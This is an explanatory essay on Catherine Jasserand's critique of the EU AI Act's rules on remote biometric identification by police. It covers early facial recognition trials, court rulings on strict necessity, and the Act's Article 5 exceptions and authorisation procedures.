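# Catherine Jasserand's critique of the EU AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification

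## Police trials of facial recognition and the start of Jasserand's research, 2018 to 2021

Catherine Jasserand is an assistant professor of law at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. She studies biometrics, the automated recognition of people from traits such as fingerprints or faces, and especially police use of facial recognition in streets, stations and other places open to the public. The European Union regulates that practice in its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted on 13 June 2024. Jasserand objects that EU lawmakers allowed some police uses without showing that the police strictly need them, and supplied safeguards instead. She came to the Act after studying trials that British and French authorities ran before the European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

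The Act's main rules on facial recognition apply to a wider category, remote biometric identification (RBI). RBI means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Facial recognition is the typical case.

### How a face becomes a match

Jasserand (2025) described the technical steps of facial recognition in *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*, a lecture to a summer school on cybercrime. A fixed camera, drone or other video device captures an image. Software finds any faces in it and improves the picture, for instance by rotating a tilted head. It then measures features such as the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose, and turns the measurements into a biometric template, a mathematical representation of the face. Finally, the system compares this template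 with one or more that it already holds.

Clearview AI, an American company, gathered billions of photographs from the web and offered police forces a search engine for faces. *Facial Recognition in the Wild* (Jasserand, 2021) summarises a complaint by the privacy group noyb, which described the company's templates as strings of 512 data points, one string for each face. Comparing two such strings gives only a degree of similarity, so a system can flag the wrong person or miss the right one. Menéndez González and Mobilio (2025), in *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, note that some of the newest systems do not use templates, which might affect how the law treats the processing.

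Facial recognition can be used for verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison of a face with a single earlier record, to check whether a person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. Identification is a one-to-many comparison of a face with a whole database, to check whether anyone in it matches. In her chapter for the same volume, Jasserand points out that identification in this technical sense means finding out whether the database already contains a person, not learning their name. The dispute over public spaces concerns identification, and the AI Act excludes pure verification from its definition of RBI. Jasserand also distinguishes facial recognition proper from software that estimates age or tries to infer emotions, which does not recognise individuals.

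In real-time, or live, use, a system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, while people are still walking past. In retrospective use, which the Act calls "post-remote", police later search material that they or others have already recorded. Jasserand considers the boundary vague because the Act doesn't define "real-time" in technical terms. She also doubts that retrospective use is harmless. At a workshop in June 2023, which Biometric Update covered in *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, she said that live use makes mass surveillance inevitable, since the system processes everyone in the camera's view. Retrospective use depends on constant recording, because otherwise there would be nothing to search when a crime came to light.

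### The legal layers

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52(1) allows restrictions on these rights only if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve an objective of general interest, and are necessary and proportionate. A measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. The test of proportionality in the strict sense comes next and weighs the measure's benefit against its harm to rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, holds that facial recognition interferes with the right to data protection as soon as a system captures facial features in order to transform them, whether or not a match follows. On that view, a trial in a shopping street affects every passer-by, including the thousands the police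 are not looking for.

The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), Directive 2016/680, ranks below the Charter and is the counterpart of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for police and criminal justice. Under these laws, an ordinary photograph or raw camera footage becomes biometric data, and also sensitive data, only once someone processes it to identify a person. Article 10 of the LED lets police process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary and subject to appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. Jasserand wrote the entry on Article 10 in a 2024 Oxford University Press commentary on the directive. Strict necessity and safeguards are separate conditions in Article 10, so safeguards cannot make up for a lack of strict necessity, a point that bears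 on her later criticism of the AI Act.

The AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It prohibits some practices and allows "high-risk" systems subject to duties on the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it. A police force that deploys a high-risk system must, for example, carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of how the system may affect people's rights. The Act prohibits live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions, and treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk. A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it and whether or not they need a ticket, so cinemas and shops count as well as streets. Police must comply with both the Act and the LED.

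### The trials

British police trials of facial recognition in 2018 first drew Jasserand to the subject, according to Biometric Update. In such trials, officers compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for. The Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police appear most often in Jasserand's bibliography on the trials. The Metropolitan Police planned to use the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2017 and at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony that November. By May 2018, British newspapers were reporting that South Wales Police's system had wrongly identified thousands of people as potential criminals.

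Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on several grounds in 2020. Urquhart and Miranda (2022) say the case raised concerns under human rights, data protection and anti-discrimination law. They also gathered the views of 26 frontline officers on live facial recognition and found scepticism about its accuracy and usefulness.

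In France, the early experiments came from local government as much as from the police. Nice tested facial recognition in February 2019, and by August *Le Monde* had reported that the national data protection authority, the CNIL, had reservations about the city's account of the results. The regional council had meanwhile decided to try the technology at two secondary schools, but an administrative court in Marseille annulled that decision in February 2020.

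In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, Yeung and Li examined live facial recognition trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They found that the trials had failed to demonstrate clear benefits and that police often ran them without adequate legal compliance, according to the summary in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*. Gikay (2026) takes the opposite view of police facial recognition in general. In a submission to a British government consultation, he wrote that both live and retrospective systems have proven effective at catching suspects and people wanted by the courts. His evidence is the Metropolitan Police's annual report for 2025, which is the force's account of its own deployments, made years after the trials, so it does little to rebut Yeung and Li's findings about the trials.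 A count of arrests also doesn't show how many of the same people officers would have found by other means.

### DATAFACE

Jasserand's doctoral thesis, which she defended in July 2019, examined what protection people keep or lose when the police reuse biometric data collected under the GDPR and a different legal regime applies. The following year she won a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for individual researchers, to study facial recognition in public spaces at KU Leuven in Belgium. The University of Groningen announced the award in *Marie Skłodowska Curie Individual Fellowship awarded to Catherine Jasserand-Breeman* (2020). Her supervisor was Els Kindt, a specialist in biometrics law. The project, DATAFACE, ran from September 2020 to August 2023 on a grant of 267,480 euros.

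In the DATAFACE project, Jasserand examined whether one can define legitimate and proportionate uses of facial recognition for surveillance. According to the project's official report in *Close Up*, on the EU research portal CORDIS, she compared practice and policy in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, with China as a partial fourth case. She also studied how the systems work, with computer scientists at the Norwegian university NTNU and on a visit to a biometrics laboratory at Michigan State University, and analysed the law on privacy and data protection. The project did not cover identity verification or other rights, such as freedom of assembly. These limits kept the legal question manageable, but they also mean that DATAFACE cannot fully describe how surveillance affects a demonstration, for example.

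The four countries in the comparison had no common model. American cities and states had passed bans, dropped moratoria or regulated police use in investigations, but the local rules did not bind federal agencies. British forces had resumed using the technology without a clear legal framework. French institutions had pushed for a law to permit experiments with facial recognition but failed to get it, and obtained algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Olympic Games instead. In China, systems that authorities had used to enforce Covid lockdowns stayed in place without clear rules. According to the University of Groningen's *DATAFACE* page, all the countries studied were nevertheless moving towards more biometric surveillance. This is a lawyer's reading of four countries, and it supports a claim about the trend but not about the number of cameras or searches.

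Britain has since left the EU, and the AI Act does not bind its police. The gap Jasserand noted in Britain has been slow to close. Tech Policy Press, in *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*, reports that the High Court's 2026 ruling in a case against the Metropolitan Police covered only the force's general policy on live facial recognition. The judges declined to consider how other forces might use the technology.

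During the project Jasserand also followed the Clearview affair, which tested existing data protection law against actual police use. In a November 2021 talk, she reported that the Swedish data protection authority had fined the country's police the equivalent of 250,000 euros for using Clearview. The authority objected to unlawful processing and to the lack of a prior impact assessment. The European Data Protection Board seriously doubted that any EU or national law could support such use. So the LED had some force, at least against officers who searched a private company's database, but trials that a police force or a city had planned and announced were a different problem.

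### Rules for experiments

Jasserand took up that problem in a book chapter on the French and British trials, *Experiments with facial recognition technologies in public spaces* (Jasserand, 2023). The chapter starts from a survey by the digital rights network EDRi, which found in 2020 that at least 15 European countries had used or tried facial recognition in public spaces, without much public debate. Jasserand asks whether data protection law is enough to govern such experiments by public authorities. She concludes that it leaves regulatory gaps and discusses three tools that might help to fill them.

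Article 27 of the LED already requires the first tool, a data protection impact assessment, where the risk to people is likely to be high. In this assessment, an organisation studies the risks of processing before it starts. Jasserand's example of high-risk processing is putting facial recognition in a public space. The weakness is that the force proposing the trial also writes the assessment.

Experimental legislation would move the decision to parliament, which would permit a time-limited trial under set conditions and judge the results before making permanent rules. The idea had supporters in France. *Facial recognition* (Baichère, 2019), a parliamentary briefing prompted partly by the Nice test, called for a legal framework for testing under real conditions, partly to keep France from depending on the technology giants. Baichère later sponsored a bill that would have combined scientific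 analysis with a public consultation.

The remaining option was the regulatory sandbox, which lets developers try out a new system under a regulator's supervision. Data protection authorities in Britain, France and Norway had already opened such sandboxes, and the draft AI Act provided for more.

The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, included the chapter in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2023* (2024), its annual selection of research for legislators. All three tools, however, regulate how an authority conducts an experiment and do not settle whether police need the technology in public spaces at all. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, with its exceptions for live police use, made that question urgent.

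### The texts of the critique

Jasserand's article "The Future AI Act and Facial Recognition Technologies in Public Spaces", published in the *European Data Protection Law Review* in 2023, assessed the draft rules while the EU institutions were still negotiating them, and found no proof of strict necessity. Her chapter in the Menéndez González and Mobilio volume, "Facial Recognition in Public Spaces and the Principle of Necessity", builds on that article and applies the analysis to the adopted Act. She wrote the chapter before the Commission issued its guidelines on prohibited AI practices in February 2025, so it doesn't cover the Commission's reading of the exceptions. The slides of her June 2025 lecture refer to the guidelines and add cases from France and Hungary, but they are teaching notes, mostly headings and short examples, and her reasoning is set out in the article and the chapter.

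## The draft Act and the test of strict necessity, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces except to find missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or safety, or catch suspects in serious crimes. All other RBI, including searches of recorded footage and live use by private companies, fell into the high-risk category. A year earlier the Commission had apparently considered going further. Menéndez González and Mobilio note that a leaked version of its 2020 White Paper on AI suggested a possible moratorium, but the published version called for a broad European debate.

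According to the extracts in *Facial Recognition Related Provisions in EC Draft AI Regulation* (2021), police who wanted to use the exceptions needed authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which in turn needed objective evidence or clear indications in favour of the search. Police also had to consider the situation and the consequences for people's rights, and to limit the search in time and space.

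The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, accepted this scheme, but on 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban both live and retrospective RBI in public spaces, for public and private users alike. The only exception allowed police to search recorded footage, with a judge's permission, to prosecute specific serious crimes. Jakubowska (2023), in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, called the vote on live facial recognition historic, but warned that some lawmakers might use the Act to claim they were protecting rights while doing the opposite.

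The EU's data protection bodies had asked for more than Parliament did. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, jointly called for a ban on RBI in public spaces in any context. Lareo, who presented the Supervisor's position, said that even the draft's limited exceptions implied mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*. He also cautioned against starting with the technology's accuracy, because necessity and proportionality come first.

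In her 2023 article, Jasserand asked whether the proposed rules passed the legal test of necessity, a narrower question than whether to ban the technology. Someone who concludes that the rules failed the test could still think that a better-argued law could allow some of the same uses.

### Necessity before proportionality

*Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017), the European Data Protection Supervisor's non-binding toolkit for EU lawmakers, presents the conditions of Article 52(1) of the Charter as a sequence. If a restriction empties a right of its basic content, the inquiry ends. Lawmakers must also describe the objective in enough detail to test the measure against it. They weigh the measure's benefits against its harms only if it proves necessary.

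Legal theorists, following the German scholar Robert Alexy, test a measure first for suitability, then for necessity, and then for proportionality in the strict sense. Suppose police want to scan faces at a football ground to find people banned from matches by a court. The scan is suitable if it can find them at all. It is necessary if no less intrusive method, such as stewards with photographs, would find them equally well. It could still be disproportionate if the people on the list had only lit flares.

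The Supervisor discusses safeguards under proportionality. A six-hour limit makes a search less harmful, but it does not show whether police could have found the person some other way. The Supervisor admits that the tests overlap in practice, and that a rule confining a measure to serious crimes may bear on both necessity and proportionality. Courts sometimes merge the tests or reverse their order. The order is therefore a recommended method, and part of Jasserand's complaint is that the courts have not followed it.

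### What the courts examined

The European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private life only where it is "necessary in a democratic society". In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that "necessary" is weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than words such as "useful" or "desirable". The state must show a pressing social need. National authorities first assess whether that need exists, and they have some latitude, which widens where European states disagree. The Court has never defined a pressing social need, and Jasserand accepts that the idea will always be partly subjective.

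In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the Court held that it was disproportionate, and therefore not necessary, for the police to indefinitely keep fingerprints and DNA from everyone who had been suspected but not convicted of a crime. In her chapter for Menéndez González and Mobilio, Jasserand criticises the Court for weighing interests without identifying what would make an interference necessary. In her view, it should have decided whether the interference was necessary before weighing those interests.

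She reads *Glukhin v Russia* the same way. Russian police had used facial recognition to identify a peaceful demonstrator in the Moscow underground, then to locate and arrest him. On 4 July 2023, twenty days after Parliament's vote, the Court ruled that this met no pressing social need. It relied on the intrusiveness of the technology, its live use and the minor nature of the offence. Jasserand finds the result logical but of little help, since the judges did not say which police uses could meet such a need. The ruling therefore gave the negotiators in Brussels no guidance on using the technology to find abducted children or terrorist suspects.

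The British *Bridges* case, which was also decided under the Convention, fits her description. According to Tracol (2025), *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of the technology proportionate but ruled against the force because officers had too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist. Clearer rules could fix that problem without anyone having to show that the force needed the system.

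The Court of Justice of the European Union applies a tougher-sounding test of strict necessity. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. An Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before the judges decide, had suggested comparing this retention with "quick freeze", in which authorities order a company to preserve particular data once they need it. The judges instead looked at the missing safeguards and so, in Jasserand's view, never decided whether blanket retention was necessary. In assessing how valuable the records were for fighting crime, the Court drew on conclusions that EU justice and interior ministers had adopted in 2002.

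In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned national laws of the same kind, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe took the view that safeguards can keep a measure within the limits of what is strictly necessary. He preferred this to the view that a measure either exceeds those limits or does not, whatever safeguards surround it. Jasserand acknowledges that the Court followed him. This is the best legal authority against her, because it would let the AI Act's drafters cite authorisations and time limits as part of the proof of necessity. But Saugmandsgaard Øe did not think that safeguards removed the need to compare a measure with its alternatives, and he told national courts to verify rigorously that no other measure, or combination of measures, would be as effective against serious crime.

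The Luxembourg record is more mixed than these two cases suggest, because the Court has sometimes compared a measure with less intrusive alternatives. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites *Schecke* (2010), a case about a rule requiring online publication of the names of everyone who received EU farm subsidies and the amounts they got. The Court objected that lawmakers had not considered milder options, such as naming only some recipients according to the size or frequency of their payments. In *Tele2*, it indicated that states could retain data in a targeted way, which is less intrusive than retaining everyone's.

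Jasserand does not want judges to go much further. She agrees that a court should not choose the best policy for the legislator, and she thinks it should not supply alternatives that the legislator never considered. She also doubts whether the Strasbourg judges were the right people to settle a political question on which European states disagree. This leaves more responsibility with lawmakers, who must compare the alternatives before the law reaches the courts if judges are to have a comparison to review.

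### Four questions and a missing child

To show what lawmakers should have asked, Jasserand draws four questions from the Supervisor's toolkit:

1. Which objective of general interest, or which rights of others, does facial recognition in public spaces serve?
2. Why is that objective critical for the functioning of society?
3. Is there scientific evidence that the technology is necessary and effective for the purpose?
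4. If so, is it the least restrictive of the effective measures?

A hypothetical case shows how much evidence these require. An eight-year-old girl has not come home from school, and police want to spend the next six hours comparing every face at the city's main station with her photograph.

The search has a clear objective, which is to protect the girl's life and safety. Jasserand accepts that protecting other people's rights, public security and the fight against serious crime are legitimate aims. The Supervisor, however, wants lawmakers to describe the problem precisely and to justify each aim separately. A runaway teenager, a toddler lost on a platform and an abducted child are different problems, and a law that covers them all as "missing persons" is harder to test for strict necessity.

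Finding a lost child matters, but to establish that the problem is critical and more than hypothetical, lawmakers would need figures on how many children go missing, how many come to harm and how soon, and how many pass through a station. If most of them turn up at a friend's house within hours, the case for biometric scanning in stations rests on a much smaller group.

Evidence of effectiveness would have to come from searches in conditions like these, with crowds, moving children and school photographs that may be a year old. It should include the number of children the system missed, because officers who trust the system may look less carefully when it gives no alert. It should also include the number of false alerts. If a system wrongly flagged one face in 10,000, it would produce about ten false alerts a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers, and officers might stop a child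 or question a parent each time. The Supervisor sets a higher threshold of effectiveness for measures that involve sensitive data, which includes biometric data.

The next step is to compare the live search with the alternatives. Officers and station staff can carry the girl's photograph, the station can broadcast an announcement, and the police can trace her phone if she has one or watch recent footage by eye. The Supervisor allows a combination of measures to count as an alternative, so the live search must be compared with all of these together. Savings in staff time do not count at this stage; they are weighed later. The useful evidence would be how quickly police found children in comparable cases with and without live identification. Speed is probably the best argument for the live search, since a train can take a child out of reach in minutes. Even so, limiting the search to one station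 rather than the whole rail network, and to six hours rather than a week, would make it less intrusive.

Jasserand asks for the least restrictive means that is equally effective, while the Supervisor also writes of "comparably" effective ones. If an alternative must be equally effective, a live search that finds the girl two minutes sooner passes the necessity test, however many thousands of other faces it processes. The objection to processing those faces would then have to be considered under proportionality. If comparable effectiveness is enough, the same search might fail the necessity test. Jasserand does not resolve this difference, which could decide the outcome for urgent searches.

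A judge who receives the request at seven in the evening can check the photograph, the place and the hours, but has no time to commission a study of search methods. Such general evidence has to exist beforehand, which is a good reason to put the questions to the legislator as well as to the authority that approves each search.

### The Commission's impact assessment

The impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal was the obvious place for such evidence. In it, the Commission acknowledged that RBI could have a chilling effect on democracy by discouraging people from demonstrating or speaking freely, but treated some uses as justified where strictly necessary and proportionate for public security. Jasserand found that the Commission based this position on replies to a public consultation from the French, Finnish, Danish and Czech governments. She found no necessity test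 and no comparison with less intrusive measures. At her June 2023 workshop, which Biometric Update covered, she added that nobody had demonstrated that the technology was effective for its stated purpose.

Four governments' replies are weak evidence of necessity. The governments said such use might be justified for important security reasons under strict conditions, which is an opinion about what the law should permit. Governments are also not impartial about whether their own police need a new power.

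Her finding that the Commission discussed no alternatives needs a qualification, because the Commission did compare ways of regulating the technology. It considered a complete ban, and it considered adding no restrictions on use in public spaces beyond the general requirements for trustworthy AI. It rejected the ban because a ban would prevent use in "duly justified" cases, such as an imminent terrorist threat. This reasoning is circular, because a necessity test should establish whether those cases justify the technology. The Commission did not compare facial recognition with other ways of finding a suspect or a missing person, so Jasserand's criticism stands on that point.

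She suspects that the exceptions were above all a political decision. Before the negotiations began, official documents had already presented similar uses as justified. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had mentioned searches for missing or abducted children, and the Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of December 2020 spoke of "detecting terrorists on the move". Even Parliament, when it called for a moratorium on police use in October 2021, acknowledged that police were using facial recognition to identify victims of trafficking and child abuse. These documents do not explain why each institution held to its position.

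The final text would assert strict necessity in a recital, without the comparison that Jasserand had found missing. One possible defence is that the EU could leave the assessment to member states. Jasserand suggests that the Luxembourg judges may have avoided a full necessity test because they thought it belonged at national level. The Supervisor's toolkit, however, treats the assessment as a task for the EU legislator and does not require a separate test for each member state.

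### Gikay's case for regulated use

In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, Gikay defended the Commission's approach while the institutions were still reviewing the draft. He described a Black man in New Jersey who spent eleven days in jail after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and he accepted that police could use live systems in discriminatory ways or that governments could use them against dissent. But he argued that the draft already dealt with such risks by confining police to a few legitimate purposes, making them justify each use and requiring independent authorisation beforehand.

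He argues that a complete ban would give up the benefits in exceptional cases and do little to reduce surveillance. Technology companies already collect vast amounts of personal data, and police in many countries already obtain footage from street cameras, often without a warrant.

Gikay's comparison with companies is the weaker one, because the fact that firms collect data for advertising does not show that police need to identify people in the street. Street cameras are a closer parallel, but most passers-by stay anonymous if nobody searches the recording, while a live system compares each face with a watchlist. Live identification is therefore a larger change than Gikay allows, even if the police install no new cameras.

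Gikay's defence of case-by-case control is stronger. A prohibition with no exceptions would also cover the rare search in which only live identification could work, whereas an independent judge might recognise such a case. This objection applies to Parliament's position on live searches but not to Jasserand's, because she doesn't argue that every police use must fail the necessity test. She and Gikay agree that a restriction on rights must be demonstrably necessary. But Gikay is content for police to demonstrate this before each deployment, while Jasserand wants lawmakers to have done so first for the whole category of use.

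### How well the technology works

Better evidence of effectiveness could narrow that disagreement, but little exists. In 2025 Tracol wrote that the benefits of facial recognition in law enforcement "lack clear quantifiable evidence". He relied on a 2024 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights about federal agencies, so his statement is about the technology in general and is not based on measurements of live systems in European streets.

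He also gives figures from Austria, where police have compared recorded footage with a database of suspects since the end of 2019. They identified 83 suspects in 581 uses, or about one for every seven uses. If the identifications were correct, that is a real benefit to investigators. But the figures are weak evidence about live searches, in which the person is still moving and officers have minutes to react, and they do not show how many of the 83 the police would have identified anyway. The Metropolitan Police's 2025 figures, which Gikay has since cited, do concern live use, but they also do not show how many people the police would have identified without it.

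Jasserand claims that the people who wanted to restrict a right had to show the need and did not. The thin evidence supports that claim, but it does not prove that live identification is unnecessary or settle what a proper study would find. Such a study would be difficult for the situations the draft exempted, because terrorist attacks and child abductions are rare, and police could not ethically withhold a promising search method from half of their missing children cases to compare the results. However, the Supervisor accepts facts as well as statistics, so lawmakers could have started with past cases and asked where the child or suspect went, which cameras were on the route, how the police found them, and whether a live match would have come sooner.

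## The adopted ban on live identification, its exceptions and its authorisation rules, 2024 to 2025

The adopted ban on live identification is narrower than the complete ban Parliament had voted for. Parliament's negotiators and the Council reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. (Jasserand's chapter for Menéndez González and Mobilio misprints the year as 2024.) Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The ban, in Article 5(1)(h), has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it since 2 August 2025. Between those dates, anyone affected could still ask a national court to stop a banned use.

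Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines go through the ban element by element, with worked examples, but they are not binding because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

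### What the ban covers

The ban applies only if five conditions are all met: the system is being used, it performs remote biometric identification, it works in real time, the space is publicly accessible, and the purpose is law enforcement.

A system is remote when the people it identifies take no active part, even if a sign announces the cameras. The European Commission contrasts surveillance cameras in the ceiling of a metro station, which are remote, with a gate where passengers present their faces instead of a ticket. Oddly, if a camera at the entrance to a nuclear plant rejects a visitor and the system then checks the face against a list of terrorists, the ban does not apply, because the visitor stepped up to the camera.

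The ban covers only the "use" of live identification systems, not the sale or installation of the equipment. In one of the Commission's examples, a city's police install cameras capable of live facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and places popular with LGBT+ people. The Act allows the installation and prohibits only the indiscriminate identification of people who pass. Because those people cannot tell whether a camera is identifying them, a ban on use alone does little to reduce the feeling of constant surveillance that Recital 32 of the Act gives as a reason for the ban.

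Real-time use includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by briefly delaying the comparison. Jasserand criticised this definition as vague before the European Commission issued its guidelines. The rule of thumb in those guidelines is that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. Identification after ten minutes could therefore count as live in a stadium during a match but as retrospective in a metro station. The rule suits the purpose of the ban, because police can act at once against someone who is still there. But it gives officers and software suppliers no fixed time limit, so her objection still largely applies.

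Under the Act, publicly accessible spaces do not include websites, prisons or border checks, but they normally include the street leading to the border post. People use public spaces to take part in politics and to meet each other. In her chapter for Menéndez González and Mobilio, Jasserand criticises the Act for regulating biometrics there without considering how surveillance changes these spaces or why the change is necessary.

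Jasserand illustrates the remaining condition, the law enforcement purpose, with a shopping mall. A mall that scans its customers' faces live for its own security is outside the ban. If the police have the mall search for shoplifters on their behalf and direct the search, the European Commission considers it illegal, because shoplifting does not fall under any exception. The mall's own system still counts as high-risk and must comply with data protection law. The Dutch regulator warned a supermarket under that law for using live facial recognition against shoplifters. The Act does not explain why lawmakers treated private use more leniently, although, as she points out, the systems work the same way and can discriminate just as police systems can. The Act also excludes systems that a state uses exclusively for national security, which matters in counter-terrorism, where the work of the police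 and the intelligence services can overlap.

### The three exceptions

Under Article 5(1)(h), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police may use live identification only as far as strictly necessary for one of three objectives.

One exception covers the targeted search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. Jasserand stressed in her 2025 lecture that the victims must be actual, not potential. Police may not scan a station for a child who is only at risk of abduction by a relative, though the same scan could become lawful if the relative takes the child. The rule on missing persons is less straightforward, because some member states treat the search for a vulnerable adult as an administrative matter when nobody suspects a crime. The European Commission concludes that a live search would then fall under the GDPR and outside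 the ban, and therefore outside the authorisation rules of Article 5.

Another objective is to prevent certain threats, for which the Act sets two thresholds. A threat to people's lives or physical safety must be specific, substantial and imminent. Jasserand's examples are hostage situations and threats to critical infrastructure. A terrorist threat must be genuine, but it can be present or foreseeable, so it does not have to be imminent. The European Commission says this threshold was inspired by Court of Justice judgments on data retention and passenger records, which required sufficiently concrete circumstances. The Commission adds that the term has its own meaning in EU law. A government therefore cannot activate the exception simply by raising its national terrorism alert level.

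The third exception lets police locate or identify a person suspected of a serious crime, to investigate or prosecute the crime or carry out a sentence. The crime must be one of sixteen listed in Annex II of the Act, and its maximum sentence under national law must be at least four years in custody, whatever sentence the suspect is likely to receive. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug and weapons trafficking, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime, but not burglary. The European Commission therefore rules out a live search for a burglar, even where police have a description from witnesses and confine the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend.

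Jasserand gives the example of police trying to identify and locate a terrorist suspect near a railway station after a serious attack. The Act can allow this search. In a similar example from the Commission, an attacker kills twelve people at a Christmas market, and police may use live systems at the nearby station and at the destinations of trains that left shortly afterwards. Jasserand's example of a use the ban prevents is live identification of protesters. Taking part in a protest is not an Annex II offence, and member states may not add objectives. The Act could allow live identification of a protester suspected of inflicting grievous bodily injury, since that offence is on the list.

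### From national law to annual report

Under Article 5(5), police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law specifying which of the three objectives, and which Annex II offences, qualify. The law must also set out how police request authorisation and who supervises them, and the state must notify the Commission of it within 30 days of adoption. A state may allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all. The European Commission confirms that, where no such law exists, all police use covered by the ban has been illegal since 2 February 2025.

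The police force must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the Commission, this has to cover the person sought, the people in the reference database and those who happen to be in the area, and address whether less intrusive alternatives exist. The force writes the assessment in general terms before first putting the system into service, and sets out the circumstances of each search later, in the request for authorisation. It must also register the system in a section of an EU database that the public cannot see.

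In urgent cases, Article 5(2) lets police start using a system before registering it, provided they register it without undue delay. Jasserand's chapter can be read as extending this exception to the impact assessment, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions only registration. A police force that has never done an assessment therefore cannot lawfully use the system, even in an urgent case.

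Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Police must submit a reasoned request, which the court or authority may grant only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. The European Commission infers from the case law that a prosecutor who has taken part in the investigation is not independent enough. Even if police have already installed a system at a city's main station, they still need authorisation to use it when they learn that a terrorist is arriving by train.

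In urgent cases, Article 5(3) lets police begin without authorisation, provided they request it within 24 hours. Jasserand writes that they must obtain it within 24 hours, which is stricter than the adopted rule. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer. A search of a few hours could end before anyone independent has examined it, and a longer one could continue while the request is pending. National law can set a deadline for the decision, which the Commission lists among the points that states may regulate.

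When the authority refuses an urgent request, police must stop using the system at once and delete all the data and results. The European Commission says this includes the biometric templates of passers-by and any watchlist that police built only for that search. It describes the duty as "without exception", yet accepts that a trustee may keep the data while police challenge the refusal. Article 5(3) does not mention this possibility.

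Even with authorisation, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as imprisonment, solely because the system found a match. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, two trained people must also verify each match separately, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

Police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, of every use of live identification, even in urgent cases. The two authorities report each year to the Commission, which publishes combined figures. The Act requires the reports to include the number and outcome of authorisation decisions, but not the number of people whom police found, missed or wrongly stopped. Unless the Commission's reporting template includes those figures, the public will not learn whether the searches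 worked.

### Strict necessity in Recital 33

Jasserand objects that these procedures take the place of a justification. In her chapter for Menéndez González and Mobilio, the only justification she finds in the Act is the claim in Recital 33 that live identification in the three situations is "strictly necessary to achieve a substantial public interest", whose importance outweighs the risks. She observes that this sentence combines a claim of necessity with a weighing of interests, and that nothing indicates whether or how lawmakers carried out either test. Recitals usually state conclusions, so the omission would matter less if the evidence were elsewhere, but the Commission's impact assessment did not provide it.

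The European Commission's guidelines also leave open whether another method would have worked equally well. They explain that lawmakers balanced society's security needs against the risks to people's rights, which describes proportionality in the strict sense.

Article 5(1)(h) makes strict necessity a condition of every lawful use, so a defender of the Act could argue that an unnecessary search remains illegal regardless of Recital 33. Jasserand answers that lawmakers have thereby passed the necessity test to the national authority that approves each search, although she allows that national laws might provide some justification. The Act requires that authority to consider the harm that would follow if police did not use the system and how using it would affect everyone's rights, but does not expressly require it to compare the search with other methods.

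The European Commission's guidelines go further than the text of the Act. Under them, the police and then the authorising body must each assess necessity and proportionality, and less intrusive alternatives should be evaluated before the system is used. This is an improvement because it adds the missing comparison with alternatives to the procedure. But the guidelines are not binding, and the police force that wants the search writes the first assessment. Neither the force nor the authorising body will have the general evidence that lawmakers would have had to gather to answer Jasserand's four questions.

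### Do the exceptions hollow out the ban?

In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), published two months before the guidelines, Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue that lawmakers failed to ban live identification effectively, and that the vague exceptions may allow a "dangerous expansion" of its use. They come close to claiming that the exceptions defeat the ban, which Jasserand does not claim.

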